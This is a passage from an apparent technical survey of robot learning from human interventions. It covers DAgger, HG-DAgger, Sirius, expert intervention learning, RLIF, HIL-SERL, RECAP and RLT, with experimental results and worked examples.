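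*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes how a pilot labelled a drone's flight among trees while the policy steered. A white line on the screen showed the policy's turn, and a red line showed the turn the pilot wanted. Besides getting no feedback from their own steering, the pilot had to react to what the drone was doing instead of what they expected it to do. If it suddenly swung towards a tree, they had to steer the other way at once or the label would be wrong. Unsafe flights also had to end early, so the dataset held only part of the data DAgger calls for. DAgger's guarantee then holds only if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

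Labelling a slowed-down recording afterwards gives people more time but still no feedback. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016), Laskey, Chuck and colleagues tried this with ten Berkeley students. Each student taught a robot arm to push one object out of a cluster of four until its centre was at least 10 cm from the others. They began by giving 20 demonstrations with a game controller. For one policy, they added 40 more demonstrations. For the other, trained with DAgger, they watched 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed, in two rounds of 20, and used a mouse to enter the movements it should have made. On 30 new arrangements of the objects, the policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and the DAgger policies about 40%.

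Poor labels seem to be part of the explanation. Five of the students later gave more demonstrations and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. Some of the mismatch may come from the devices, since the students demonstrated with a controller and labelled with a mouse. The robot's bad attempts also took it to places from which it had to back up or change direction sharply. Those movements are harder to learn, and on held-out data the DAgger policies had an average error of 3.4 mm per movement, compared with 2.1 mm for the others.

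DAgger did not always have an advantage over cloning, even with a perfect expert. Laskey and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random grid worlds, using a program as the expert. DAgger did better when the policy was a simple linear classifier. When the policy was a deep decision tree, which can represent the expert's behaviour, the two methods learned equally fast, as the theory of cloning predicts for its "easy regime".

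They also construct a case in which DAgger can settle on the worse of two policies and stay there however much data it collects. The learner makes three turns, and its policy can only be "always left" or "always right". The correct sequence is left, left, left, but after a wrong first turn the best continuation is right, right. A learner that always turns right therefore collects the labels left, right, right. Most of these are "right", so retraining changes nothing. A learner can start with this policy if, by chance, too many of the first demonstrations include a wrong first turn and a recovery. The theorem still holds, because "always right" is the best match for the labels in the states this learner visits. A policy that can turn left first and right later avoids the problem, so large neural networks are less prone to it than simple learners.

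### Letting the person take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that mixing in the expert's actions at random does not solve the labelling problem when the expert is a person. Control jumps between the driver and the policy from one step to the next. This can feel to the driver like a lag in the steering, and people who sense that they have lost authority over a machine tend to overcorrect. They propose human gating, the "HG" in the title, in which the person decides who is in control.

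The policy drives until the person sees it entering an unsafe state. The person then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the person's actions during the intervention go into the dataset, paired with what the learner's own sensors recorded. The next policy trains on these together with all the earlier data, including the initial demonstrations. Unlike in DAgger, the person does not label most of the states the learner visits, but can feel the effect of every command they give.

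Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres, which the learner had to weave between. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 of a driver's actions, and then trained for up to five more rounds, each adding 2,000 actions. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and departures from the road fastest and most steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when β had fallen and the policy was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag was making the driver's labels worse, though they didn't measure this.

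Kelly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real car and simulated obstacles, which the driver could see, while a second person served as safety driver. Over roughly a kilometre of testing, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or departures. A single collision and a single departure could easily be chance, and the researchers say these results show only that the method deserves more real-world testing.

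HG-DAgger also uses the driver's takeovers to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty. The policy is an ensemble of networks trained for the same task, and its uncertainty is measured by how much their outputs differ. The system records this uncertainty at each takeover and averages the last quarter of the records to get the threshold. In simulation, rollouts that began above the threshold had 12 times the collision rate and 20 times the road-departure rate of those that began below it. Later robot-gated methods use similar signals to trigger requests for human help automatically.

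Human-gated takeover is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react to it quickly. It also requires someone to watch the whole time (*TimelyDAgger*, 2026). Despite these limits it is still in use, for example in *DeMaVLA* (2026), which applies it to a vision-language-action model that folds clothes. Another recent method, *BlenDAgger* (2026), blends the person's corrections with the policy's actions instead of switching control between them.

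### Before, during and after a takeover

HG-DAgger discards everything the learner did by itself, whereas Sirius, the system presented in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023), keeps most of it. Sirius is meant for a robot already at work. An operator watches the arm and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves in six directions, so that every job succeeds while the policy is still learning. The operator returns control by no longer moving the device (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022 preprint).

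Sirius sorts every recorded step into one of four classes: demonstrations, the robot's own steps, the person's steps during a takeover, and the robot's last 15 steps before a takeover. Fifteen steps take about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. The new policy trains by weighted behaviour cloning, in which each step's log loss is multiplied by a weight

w = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the share of class c in the recorded data and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for takeovers and zero for the steps just before them. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other steps fill the remainder.

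The recorded shares in this example are invented, but the weights follow from the rule:

| Class of step | Recorded share | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot, well before or after a takeover | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Robot, last 15 steps before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Person, during a takeover | 10% | 50% | 5 |

A correction here counts about eleven times as much as an ordinary robot step. After the person hands back control, the robot's steps are classed as ordinary again, except those in the two seconds before the next takeover.

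Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and hanging a tool on a hook, and on two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Each task began with 30 to 80 demonstrations. Three rounds of work and retraining followed, each lasting until the operator's corrections totaled a third as many steps as the initial demonstrations. Sirius then had the highest success rate on all four tasks, and Liu and colleagues reported an advantage over the best earlier methods of 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. The closest competitor, Intervention Weighted Regression, also gives corrections half the total weight but treats all other steps alike. Plain cloning did poorly on Sirius's data because it copied the robot's mistakes. A reinforcement-learning method also did poorly on that data, because the operator had ensured that every recorded job succeeded.

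In further tests on the simulated tasks, success fell when any one class lost its special weighting, and also when corrections made up much more or much less than half of the training data. Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the memory to 500 rollouts, out of more than 3,000 for the nut task and more than 1,600 for the tool task. Keeping the rollouts with the most takeovers worked as well as keeping everything, or better, and training converged in half the time. The other selection methods, including random choice and keeping the newest rollouts, all did worse than the full dataset.

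The operator's share of the work shrank from round to round, and on the nut task takeovers became rarer and shorter. But a single operator supervised each task, and the real-robot figures come from one trained policy per method, tested 32 times. Another operator with a different tolerance for risk would have taken over at other moments, and the two-second window might not have suited them.

### Demonstrations, then interventions

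In these studies the corrections come on top of demonstrations, so the gains might be due to extra human effort. Goecks and colleagues addressed this in their drone-landing experiment by fixing the number of flights each person took part in. Four people each trained policies in three ways: with demonstrations only, with interventions only, and with demonstrations for the first half of the flights and interventions for the second half. They did this with totals of 4, 8, 12 and 20 flights, starting each time from a randomly initialised network. The network trained continuously in the background, so a correction could affect the drone's behaviour within the same session. Each finished policy then attempted 100 landings.

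| Flights with a person | Demonstrations only | Half demonstrations, half interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.00% (± 8.95) | 74.75% (± 9.38) |
| 20 | 76.25% (± 2.72) | 90.25% (± 5.63) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors across the four people. The mixture also did best at 12 flights, but not at 4. Interventions alone did worst at 8, 12 and 20 flights, because with a random network the person has almost nothing to correct except erratic flying.

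The mixture also required less human flying. At 20 flights it used an average of 1,574.5 human-controlled steps, 38% fewer than demonstrations alone, because in the second half the person flew only when necessary. At 10.5 steps a second, that is about two and a half minutes on the joystick instead of four. Averaged over all four flight totals, the success rate was 12.8 percentage points higher with 32% fewer human steps. Goecks and colleagues held the number of attended flights equal. Measuring human effort by joystick time favours the mixture even more, but measuring it by attention brings the comparison closer to even, because the person had to watch the whole flight in either case.

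They attribute the result to the states that the data cover, since extra demonstrations mostly add steady approaches, while interventions add recoveries. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the theory behind DAgger, but four people is a very small sample. If we treat the two groups as independent, the 14-point difference at 20 flights is a little over twice its standard error, and the 21-point difference at 8 flights is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

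Goecks and colleagues also trained the drone with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using only a reward for a successful landing. When the drone controlled only pitch and roll, with the descent and heading fixed, it learned to land every time after about 500 flights. When it also had to control the throttle, it succeeded less than 5% of the time after 1,000 flights. With all four controls, which the human-trained policies used, it never learned to land.

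### What a takeover means

Training on a person's corrective actions is fairly safe, because the person chose them in those states. Drawing conclusions about what the robot did before the takeover is riskier, because the recording shows only that the person took over. The robot's last action may have been wrong, the person may have anticipated a problem, or they may have lost patience with a robot that was slow but safe.

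The last action before an intervention is unlikely to be the usual cause of the problem, because people take time to react, so there is little reason to penalise that step alone. Sirius's operator took about two seconds to respond, during which the robot carried out 15 more actions, so the original mistake usually came earlier. The last action may even have been a reasonable attempt to recover. The study of production cars in China is consistent with this, as shifting the drivers' corrections to earlier moments was part of what improved its driving model.

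A supervisor with foresight intervenes because of where the machine is heading, before anything has visibly gone wrong. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, studied such a case with a one-tenth-scale car that plans 15 steps, or about three metres, ahead. By the time the car reaches a bad state, it has usually been planning to go there for all 15 steps, so they mark the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. They consider the length of the plan more important here than the driver's reaction time. Liu and colleagues chose the same number of steps for a different reason, and neither choice would necessarily suit another machine.

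If the supervisor took over out of impatience, the steps before the takeover may be harmless. Leaving them out of training does little harm, but marking them as bad would teach the robot to avoid good states. Sirius's weight of zero is therefore the more cautious choice, because it works tolerably under all three explanations. Success fell when Liu and colleagues gave those steps ordinary weight, so they were worse to copy than the robot's other steps, but this result doesn't show whether they were dangerous or just slow.

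How reliably a takeover indicates bad behaviour also depends on how good the policy already is. Suppose that 5% of all two-second stretches are bad, and that the supervisor takes over in 80% of the bad stretches and in 5% of the good ones, out of nervousness or impatience. Then 4% of all stretches are bad and interrupted, and 4.75% are good and interrupted, so only about 46% of takeovers respond to bad behaviour. If training reduces the bad stretches to 1% and the supervisor's habits stay the same, that proportion falls to about 14%. Supervisors may well relax as a robot improves, and Sirius's operator did intervene less over time, but a fixed rule that everything before a takeover is bad could still become less accurate as training succeeds.

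How readily the supervisor steps in also affects learning. Spencer and colleagues varied this in simulation, using a program as the supervisor, and found that a moderate level of intervention worked best. A very eager supervisor kept the car from encountering varied situations, so learning took more of the supervisor's time. With a very passive supervisor, the car was hardly ever corrected and failed to learn. These simulations don't show when real people intervene. Methods such as *GAINS* (2026) are now designed to learn from inconsistent intervention signals.

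### What the absence of a takeover shows

For most of a rollout, the supervisor does not intervene. Spencer and colleagues argue that this is also information, because a person who could take over and doesn't is accepting the learner's actions as good enough, even if they would have chosen different ones.

Their method, expert intervention learning (EIL), trains a function Q(s, a) that gives each action in each state a cost. The policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Three kinds of recorded step put different constraints on Q, where B is a fixed threshold:

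- If the learner acted and no takeover followed soon after, the step was good enough, so Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- If the learner acted shortly before a takeover, the step was bad, so Q(s, a) > B.
- If the person acted, their action was the best available, so Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. Unlike a value function, which predicts future rewards, Q only has to put acceptable and unacceptable steps on the right sides of the threshold and rank the person's own actions first.

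Spencer and colleagues use an example to show what HG-DAgger may miss by ignoring the learner's own steps. A car reaches a fork where only the left branch leads to trouble. Each time it goes left, the person takes over and steers it to safety. A policy trained only on these corrections can learn the rescue perfectly and still go left every time, because its data doesn't cover the choice at the fork. EIL, by contrast, marks the left turn as bad. The example is a little unfair to HG-DAgger as Kelly and colleagues describe it, since their dataset starts with full demonstrations, which would normally show the driver going right. It applies where those demonstrations are few or don't cover the choice that leads to trouble.

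In simulation, EIL needed fewer total steps and fewer expert steps than cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger. The results were more mixed on the real miniature car with a human supervisor. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car could reliably take a sharp right turn without a collision. Jerkiness measures how abruptly the steering changed once training was complete, so lower values mean smoother steering.

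| Method | Steps under human control | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Not achieved in 1,680 | Not achieved in 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner than EIL, with half as many steps in total, and kept slightly further from obstacles. But it weaved, probably because its data was mostly abrupt rescues. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches when nobody took over. In this test, that made its steering almost as smooth as the driver's but did not speed up learning. Neither method took much human effort. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports a total of about one minute of expert control.

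When the operator does not take over, EIL treats the robot's steps only as acceptable, while Sirius treats them as worth repeating and clones them at a reduced weight. Sirius's stronger assumption is reasonable when every job ends in success, but it can also preserve habits that the operator merely tolerated.

Both assumptions fail if the supervisor looks away or judges similar situations differently at different times. Spencer and colleagues tested the effect of inconsistent judgment in a simulated racing game. Their supervisor was a trained network that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned fastest at first but then stopped improving. Such a supervisor fails to take over during some bad steps, so they are recorded as good ones, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct the error.

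Later work tries to model the supervisor instead of relying on a fixed rule. *MILE* (2025) criticises earlier methods for weighting uninterrupted steps by rules of thumb, and models how interventions come about, including why a person chooses not to intervene. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives each combination of state and action a probability of intervention, so a bad action can sometimes occur without one. It also tests delayed reactions. In that work the person can intervene only with an emergency stop, so the learner never sees a corrective action. It has to start from a policy with some prior knowledge of the task and infer from the stops alone what to do differently.

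## Combining human corrections with reinforcement learning

A policy that only copies a person can't reliably outperform that person. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all penalise any departure from the person's action, even one that would have finished the job sooner. If a teleoperator fumbles for three seconds while plugging in a cable, a perfect imitator will reproduce the delay.

An imitator can outperform its teacher to some extent, because it can average out random slips or draw on more than one teacher. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested HG-DAgger on a simulated robot hand that turns a pen, using a scale on which a reference expert scores 100. With corrections from a program that scored about 40, the learner reached 60. Some of that probably came from the recordings it started with, because cloning without any corrections scored 54. With corrections from a program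 that scored about 10, the learner reached only 29, which is worse than it did with no corrections.

### What a reward adds

A reward provides a standard other than resemblance to the teacher. Many off-policy methods learn a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. (The Q in expert intervention learning was not an estimate of reward.) For each recorded step, training moves Q(s, a) towards

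r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the current policy would take there, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high Q, no matter who first tried them.

Suppose a robot has jammed a memory card, and a person lifts the card clear, realigns it and presses it in, taking 80 steps. The critic learns that lifting leads to success. If the learner later finds a quicker way to press the card in from the realigned position, the value of the lift rises, and the policy can keep the person's lift while replacing the slow ending. The preference for speed comes from the discount factor γ, and imitation alone would not provide it. With a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.98, success after 80 steps has a discounted value of 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20 at the start, compared with 0.36 for success after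 50 steps.

Demonstrations and corrections still supply the first successes, and the reward then allows the learner to improve on them.

### HIL-SERL

HIL-SERL is the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 preprint that *Science Robotics* published in 2025. Jianlan Luo, the first author of RLIF, built it with three colleagues at Berkeley. Training a new task goes as follows:

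1. Choose the cameras, crop their images to the relevant area and shrink them to 128 by 128 pixels. A vision network already trained on ordinary photographs extracts features from them.
2. Steer the robot by hand to record about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. Train a classifier to tell them apart. It supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
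3. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations and put them in a demonstration buffer.
4. Let the robot practise while a person watches. The person takes over with a SpaceMouse when the robot is stuck or heading for a state it can't recover from, and then hands control back.
5. Meanwhile, update the critic and the policy continuously. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstration buffer and half from the buffer of practice data.
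6. Intervene less as the policy improves, until it no longer needs help.

Because corrections go into both buffers, training replays them more often than the robot's own steps. If the demonstration buffer holds 4,000 steps and the practice buffer 20,000, each correction is replayed six times as often. Unlike the weights in Sirius, the extra replay doesn't force the policy to copy the correction, because the policy can still learn a different action that the critic rates higher.

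The HIL-SERL paper warns against repeated long interventions that end in success, because they make the critic's value estimates too high and can destabilise training, especially early on. This is probably because the critic credits the robot's bad positions with successes that only the person could have achieved from there. The policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

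The main baseline was HG-DAgger, trained on the same number of episodes with a similar number of interventions. For object flipping and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where correcting the robot mid-motion is impractical, the baseline was plain behavior cloning from 200 and 50 demonstrations, respectively. The table shows eight of the twelve individual tasks, each tested 100 times.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per run, imitation | Seconds per run, HIL-SERL |
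|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit a car dashboard (two arms) | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
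| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Over all twelve tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, or 54% without the two tasks that used plain cloning. The average run took 9.6 seconds with imitation and 5.4 seconds with HIL-SERL. A hundred successes in a hundred trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. In a longer test, three of the learned policies, linked by scripted movements, assembled an IKEA shelf in ten out of ten attempts, while imitation succeeded in one out of ten.

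Both methods had the same human help, but HG-DAgger discards the robot's unassisted steps, while reinforcement learning can use them because the reward shows which ones led to success. During memory-card training with reinforcement learning, the positions the robot visited gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot. With HG-DAgger, they stayed more spread out. The robots trained with reinforcement learning also recovered from disturbances. For example, when an experimenter forced a gripper open during the dashboard task, the robot grasped the part again and carried on, though the researchers showed this in videos and did not count successes.

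To isolate the value of the corrections, the researchers also removed them and raised the number of demonstrations from 20 to 200. Success was 48% for the memory card, 0% for the dashboard and 100% for flipping. Corrections therefore made a large difference on the first two tasks, which require continual adjustment during contact, and none on flipping, which is mostly a single rehearsed motion. The Jenga policy reached 100% without corrections, with 30 demonstrations and practice.

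Reinforcement-learning methods that keep the learner close to a cloned policy or to the demonstrations did worse on contact tasks. The best of them, IBRL, reached 75% success on the memory card task but 0% on the dashboard task, probably because the cloned policy it relied on was poor for that task.

The tests did not vary the surroundings much, and training started from scratch for each task. The researchers were unsure whether the approach would extend to much longer tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this family of methods for applying reinforcement learning to the whole task instead of separating its stages, and for not explicitly handling changes in the camera images. HIL-SERL is still used as a baseline, for example in *ReF-HIL* (2026), which also starts from 20 demonstrations and adds corrections through a SpaceMouse.

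### The takeover as a penalty

HIL-SERL needs a success classifier for each task. A year earlier, RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) trained policies without any task reward. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a human takes over and 0 to every other step, so a policy trained to maximise the total learns to avoid interventions.

Luo and colleagues argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment. RLIF would instead teach the policy to avoid the situation that made the driver brake.

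Penalising only the last step can still discourage the original mistake, because the critic propagates the penalty back to earlier states. This matters because the evidence indicates that the original mistake usually comes before the last step. With γ = 0.99, a state from which a takeover is unavoidable in 15 steps has a value of −0.99¹⁵, or about −0.86. The left turn at Spencer and colleagues' fork in the road therefore gets a low value, even though the penalty arrives much later.

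The signal is sound only if the timing of takeovers depends on how good the robot's actions are. Luo and colleagues make this precise by assuming that the person has a private standard, Q_ref, for judging actions. The person takes over with probability β, for example 0.95, when

Q_ref(s, person's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. The margin δ is how much worse the robot's action has to be before the person objects. The person may judge well and still act badly, as a football fan can spot a poor pass without being able to make a good one.

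Under this model, occasional false alarms do limited harm. With β = 0.95, bad actions bring an average immediate penalty of 0.95 and good ones 0.05, so good actions still score better. This remains true when the policy is so good that most takeovers are false alarms, although the learner then needs more data to detect the difference. False alarms with a pattern are worse because the robot learns the pattern. For example, a supervisor who is nervous about fast movements and interrupts even safe ones will teach the robot to be slow. A supervisor who reacts only to danger will never interrupt a robot that stands still, so standing still brings no penalty.

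For a person who meets the assumptions, the theory bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_person) + δε / (1 − γ)

V* is the value of the best policy, V_ref is the value of the policy behind the person's judgement, and V_person is the value of the person's own behaviour. The last term depends on δ and on ε, which is the higher of the two rates at which the learned policy disagrees with the policy behind the person's judgement and with the person's own behaviour. In the same framework, DAgger's bound replaces the minimum with V* − V_person.

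Suppose, for illustration, that V* is 100, V_ref 95 and V_person 60, with δ = 1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. RLIF's shortfall is then at most 5 + 5 = 10, and DAgger's at most 40 + 5 = 45 if ε is the same. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, which goes a little too far because they compare only upper bounds, and ε can differ between the methods. The bounds do show that DAgger is limited by the person's skill, while RLIF can also benefit from their judgement. But once the person is content with the robot's behaviour, the penalties no longer drive it to improve.

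Simulations with weak experts show how much the timing matters. The first column gives the expert's own score.

| Task | Expert | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random takeovers | RLIF, takeovers based on Q_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | About 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

The result of 75 for hopping with random takeovers is unreliable because the spread between runs was ±29. In further tests, performance fell as Luo and colleagues made Q_ref less accurate.

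These simulated supervisors are programmed to follow the assumed rule, so they can't show whether people follow it. Two tests with a real robot and a human operator are encouraging. In one, the robot learned to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding 100% of the time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation. In the other, it learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. The method suits cloth unfolding because it is hard to write a program that recognises an unfolded cloth, but a person can easily see when the robot is going wrong.

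### RECAP and π*0.6

HIL-SERL and RLIF train small networks on tasks that last seconds. RECAP, which Amin and colleagues used at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains an entire vision-language-action model on tasks that last 5 to 15 minutes. At 50 commands a second, a five-minute task takes 15,000 steps.

The longer the task, the harder it is to trace a failure to its cause. In an example from the company's account, a robot struggles to lock a portafilter, the handled basket of an espresso machine, into place because it had grasped it at the wrong angle. RECAP uses a value function to find such earlier mistakes.

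Its reward is the same for every task. Each step costs 1, success ends the episode at no further cost, and failure brings a large penalty. In a successful episode, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. A network with a 670-million-parameter backbone learns to predict this from the camera images and the instruction, by comparing its predictions with how recorded episodes actually ended. Each action then gets an advantage, calculated over N steps instead of one:

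A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now)

Suppose the network predicts 1,000 more steps. A second later, after 50 steps, it predicts 930. The advantage is −50 − 930 + 1,000 = +20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the new prediction were 980, the advantage would be −30.

RECAP turns the advantage into a text label, which is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to predict the recorded action from the observation, the instruction and this label. In use, the model always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in the training data. The value function doesn't have to run on the robot.

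Labelled imitation can produce a policy better than its data. Suppose past policies gripped a cup by the rim 70% of the time and by the handle 30% of the time, and that 20% of rim grips and 80% of handle grips earned a positive label. Positive rim grips then make up 14% of all grips and positive handle grips 24%, so 63% of positive grips are by the handle. A model asked for a positive action will therefore use the handle about twice as often as before. The method still imitates recorded actions, but selects among them by their results, so it cannot reliably discover a grip that no person or earlier policy has tried.

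Training has a general stage and a task-specific one:

1. Train the value function, and then the labelled policy, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task, all labelled positive.
3. Run the policy on the task. People label each episode as a success or failure, and an expert may watch some episodes and take over.
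4. Retrain the value function and the policy on all the data for the task, starting again from the general models to prevent drift. Repeat from step 3 if necessary.

Each round of retraining took about 200 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, though this ranged from 20 to 520 hours.

Amin and colleagues label every intervention as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This brings back part of the limit that imitation places on performance, because the robot is trained to repeat even slow or clumsy corrections. They acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and that a takeover disrupts the run. They see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find itself, while the robot's own practice refines the rest.

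Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful runs per hour. They compared the final model with one that had the same general training and task demonstrations but no practice on the task. Throughput more than doubled for espresso and for folding varied laundry, and the failure rate fell by about half. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. In longer runs, robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

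For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 autonomous episodes raised throughput by 50%. For boxes, each round had 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with interventions. Throughput fell in the first round but doubled in the second, and by the end the robot folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 episodes, it succeeded 97% of the time.

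These results don't show how much the interventions contributed. The T-shirt rounds used none, so autonomous practice can be enough where the starting policy already usually succeeds. The box rounds used both interventions and autonomous practice, and no experiment removed only the interventions. When Amin and colleagues removed the autonomous data, performance on T-shirts and shorts got worse. They describe this version as trained on demonstrations and interventions, but the two T-shirt rounds had no interventions, so it is unclear which corrections it used. They report that the relative value of corrections and practice depends on the task and that using both generally works best. HIL-SERL's experiment without corrections is better evidence of how much corrections contribute, though its tasks were much shorter.

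With the same data, two other ways of improving the policy did worse on laundry. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates high-advantage actions more strongly, produced a policy that succeeded reasonably often but was much slower. PPO needed such tight limits on each update that the policy improved little.

### RLT and faster practice

RECAP retrains the whole model between rounds, whereas Physical Intelligence's next method, RLT, learns while the robot practises and improves only the hardest few seconds of a task. Xu and colleagues first fine-tune a vision-language-action model on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of the task and then freeze it. An added network compresses the model's internal features into a short vector called the "RL token". A small policy and a small critic take this vector as input, along with measurements such as the arm's position.

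The large model proposes a chunk of actions, and the small policy edits the first ten, which cover a fifth of a second. Training minimises

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the small networks' input, a the edited chunk, ã the proposed one and β the price of departing from the proposal. The policy thus stays close to the large model unless the critic predicts that a change will pay off. In half of the training examples, Xu and colleagues hide the proposal from the small policy so that it can't just copy it. If a person intervenes, their actions replace the proposal in the stored data. The β term then pulls the policy towards the correction, but the critic can still outweigh it. RLT therefore treats corrections less rigidly than RECAP does.

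Xu and colleagues tested RLT on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Training took 400 to 1,000 episodes, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the critical phases became up to three times as fast. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the median length of the Ethernet insertion as 228 steps for the original model, 146 for human teleoperators and 66 after RLT. At 50 steps a second, that is about 4.6, 2.9 and 1.3 seconds. Half of the final policy's runs were faster than every human demonstration. When the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which nobody had demonstrated.

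The Ethernet task also directly tests the imitation ceiling. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the large model by imitation on the demonstrations and the same interventions that RLT received. The fine-tuned model succeeded about as often as RLT but gained much less speed. On this fairly easy task, copying the corrections was enough for reliability, but exceeding the teacher's speed required a reward.

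HIL-SERL failed on the Ethernet task. The robot received 50 commands a second instead of HIL-SERL's usual 10, and the setup lacked the box that normally limits where the arm can explore. At the higher rate, a ten-second insertion takes 500 decisions, and the critic's repeated updates have to carry a single reward at the end back to the first decision. Choosing actions in chunks of ten reduces the number of decisions to 50. The failure shows how much HIL-SERL depends on its settings, but doesn't contradict its success under the conditions it was designed for.

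Removing the penalty for departing from the large model's proposal hurt RLT more than any other change. Replacing the RL token with features from an ordinary vision network halved throughput. None of the tests removed the human interventions, so, as with RECAP, their separate contribution is unknown.

The following month, Physical Intelligence released *π0.7* (2026), a general model that it says matches fine-tuned specialists on a wide range of dexterous tasks. If that holds more broadly, robots may need less practice on each new task, although the comparison doesn't show how much human corrections contributed to the original specialists' performance.

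### What the person still has to provide

All of these methods need a signal of success or failure, and a flawed signal can teach the wrong behaviour. HIL-SERL's classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate on test images, but a classifier that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it mistook 1% of failed images for successes, independently each time, 63% of failed 100-step runs would earn a reward at some point. Real errors cluster in similar images, so the true figure would differ, but a learner could then find those images and return to them. The HIL-SERL team collected extra examples where necessary to reduce such errors. In RECAP, people judge each episode by criteria such as how neatly the robot folded the shirt, and in RLT, an operator marks success or failure. RLIF replaces task labels with a supervisor's interruptions, which must be informative.

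The scene also has to be reset after each attempt. HIL-SERL uses scripted movements where possible and a person otherwise, while RECAP still relies on people. Resets can take much longer than the practice itself. The Ethernet training lasted two hours, of which the robot spent 15 minutes on the task and the rest went to resets and other overhead.

During training, a person usually has to stay nearby to take over. RLT's operator also decides when the small policy should take control from the large model, though the large model can learn from the operator's choices to make this switch itself. Xu and colleagues suggest that learned reward models and predictions of progress could automate more of the work, but their system still needed a person for rewards, corrections and switching.

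## Learning from human evaluations

When a person only evaluates what the policy does, the policy has no human actions to copy, so the training method has to turn feedback such as "good" into a change in behaviour. It can do this in at least three ways, and the same praise can lead to quite different behaviour under each.

### Three readings of "good"

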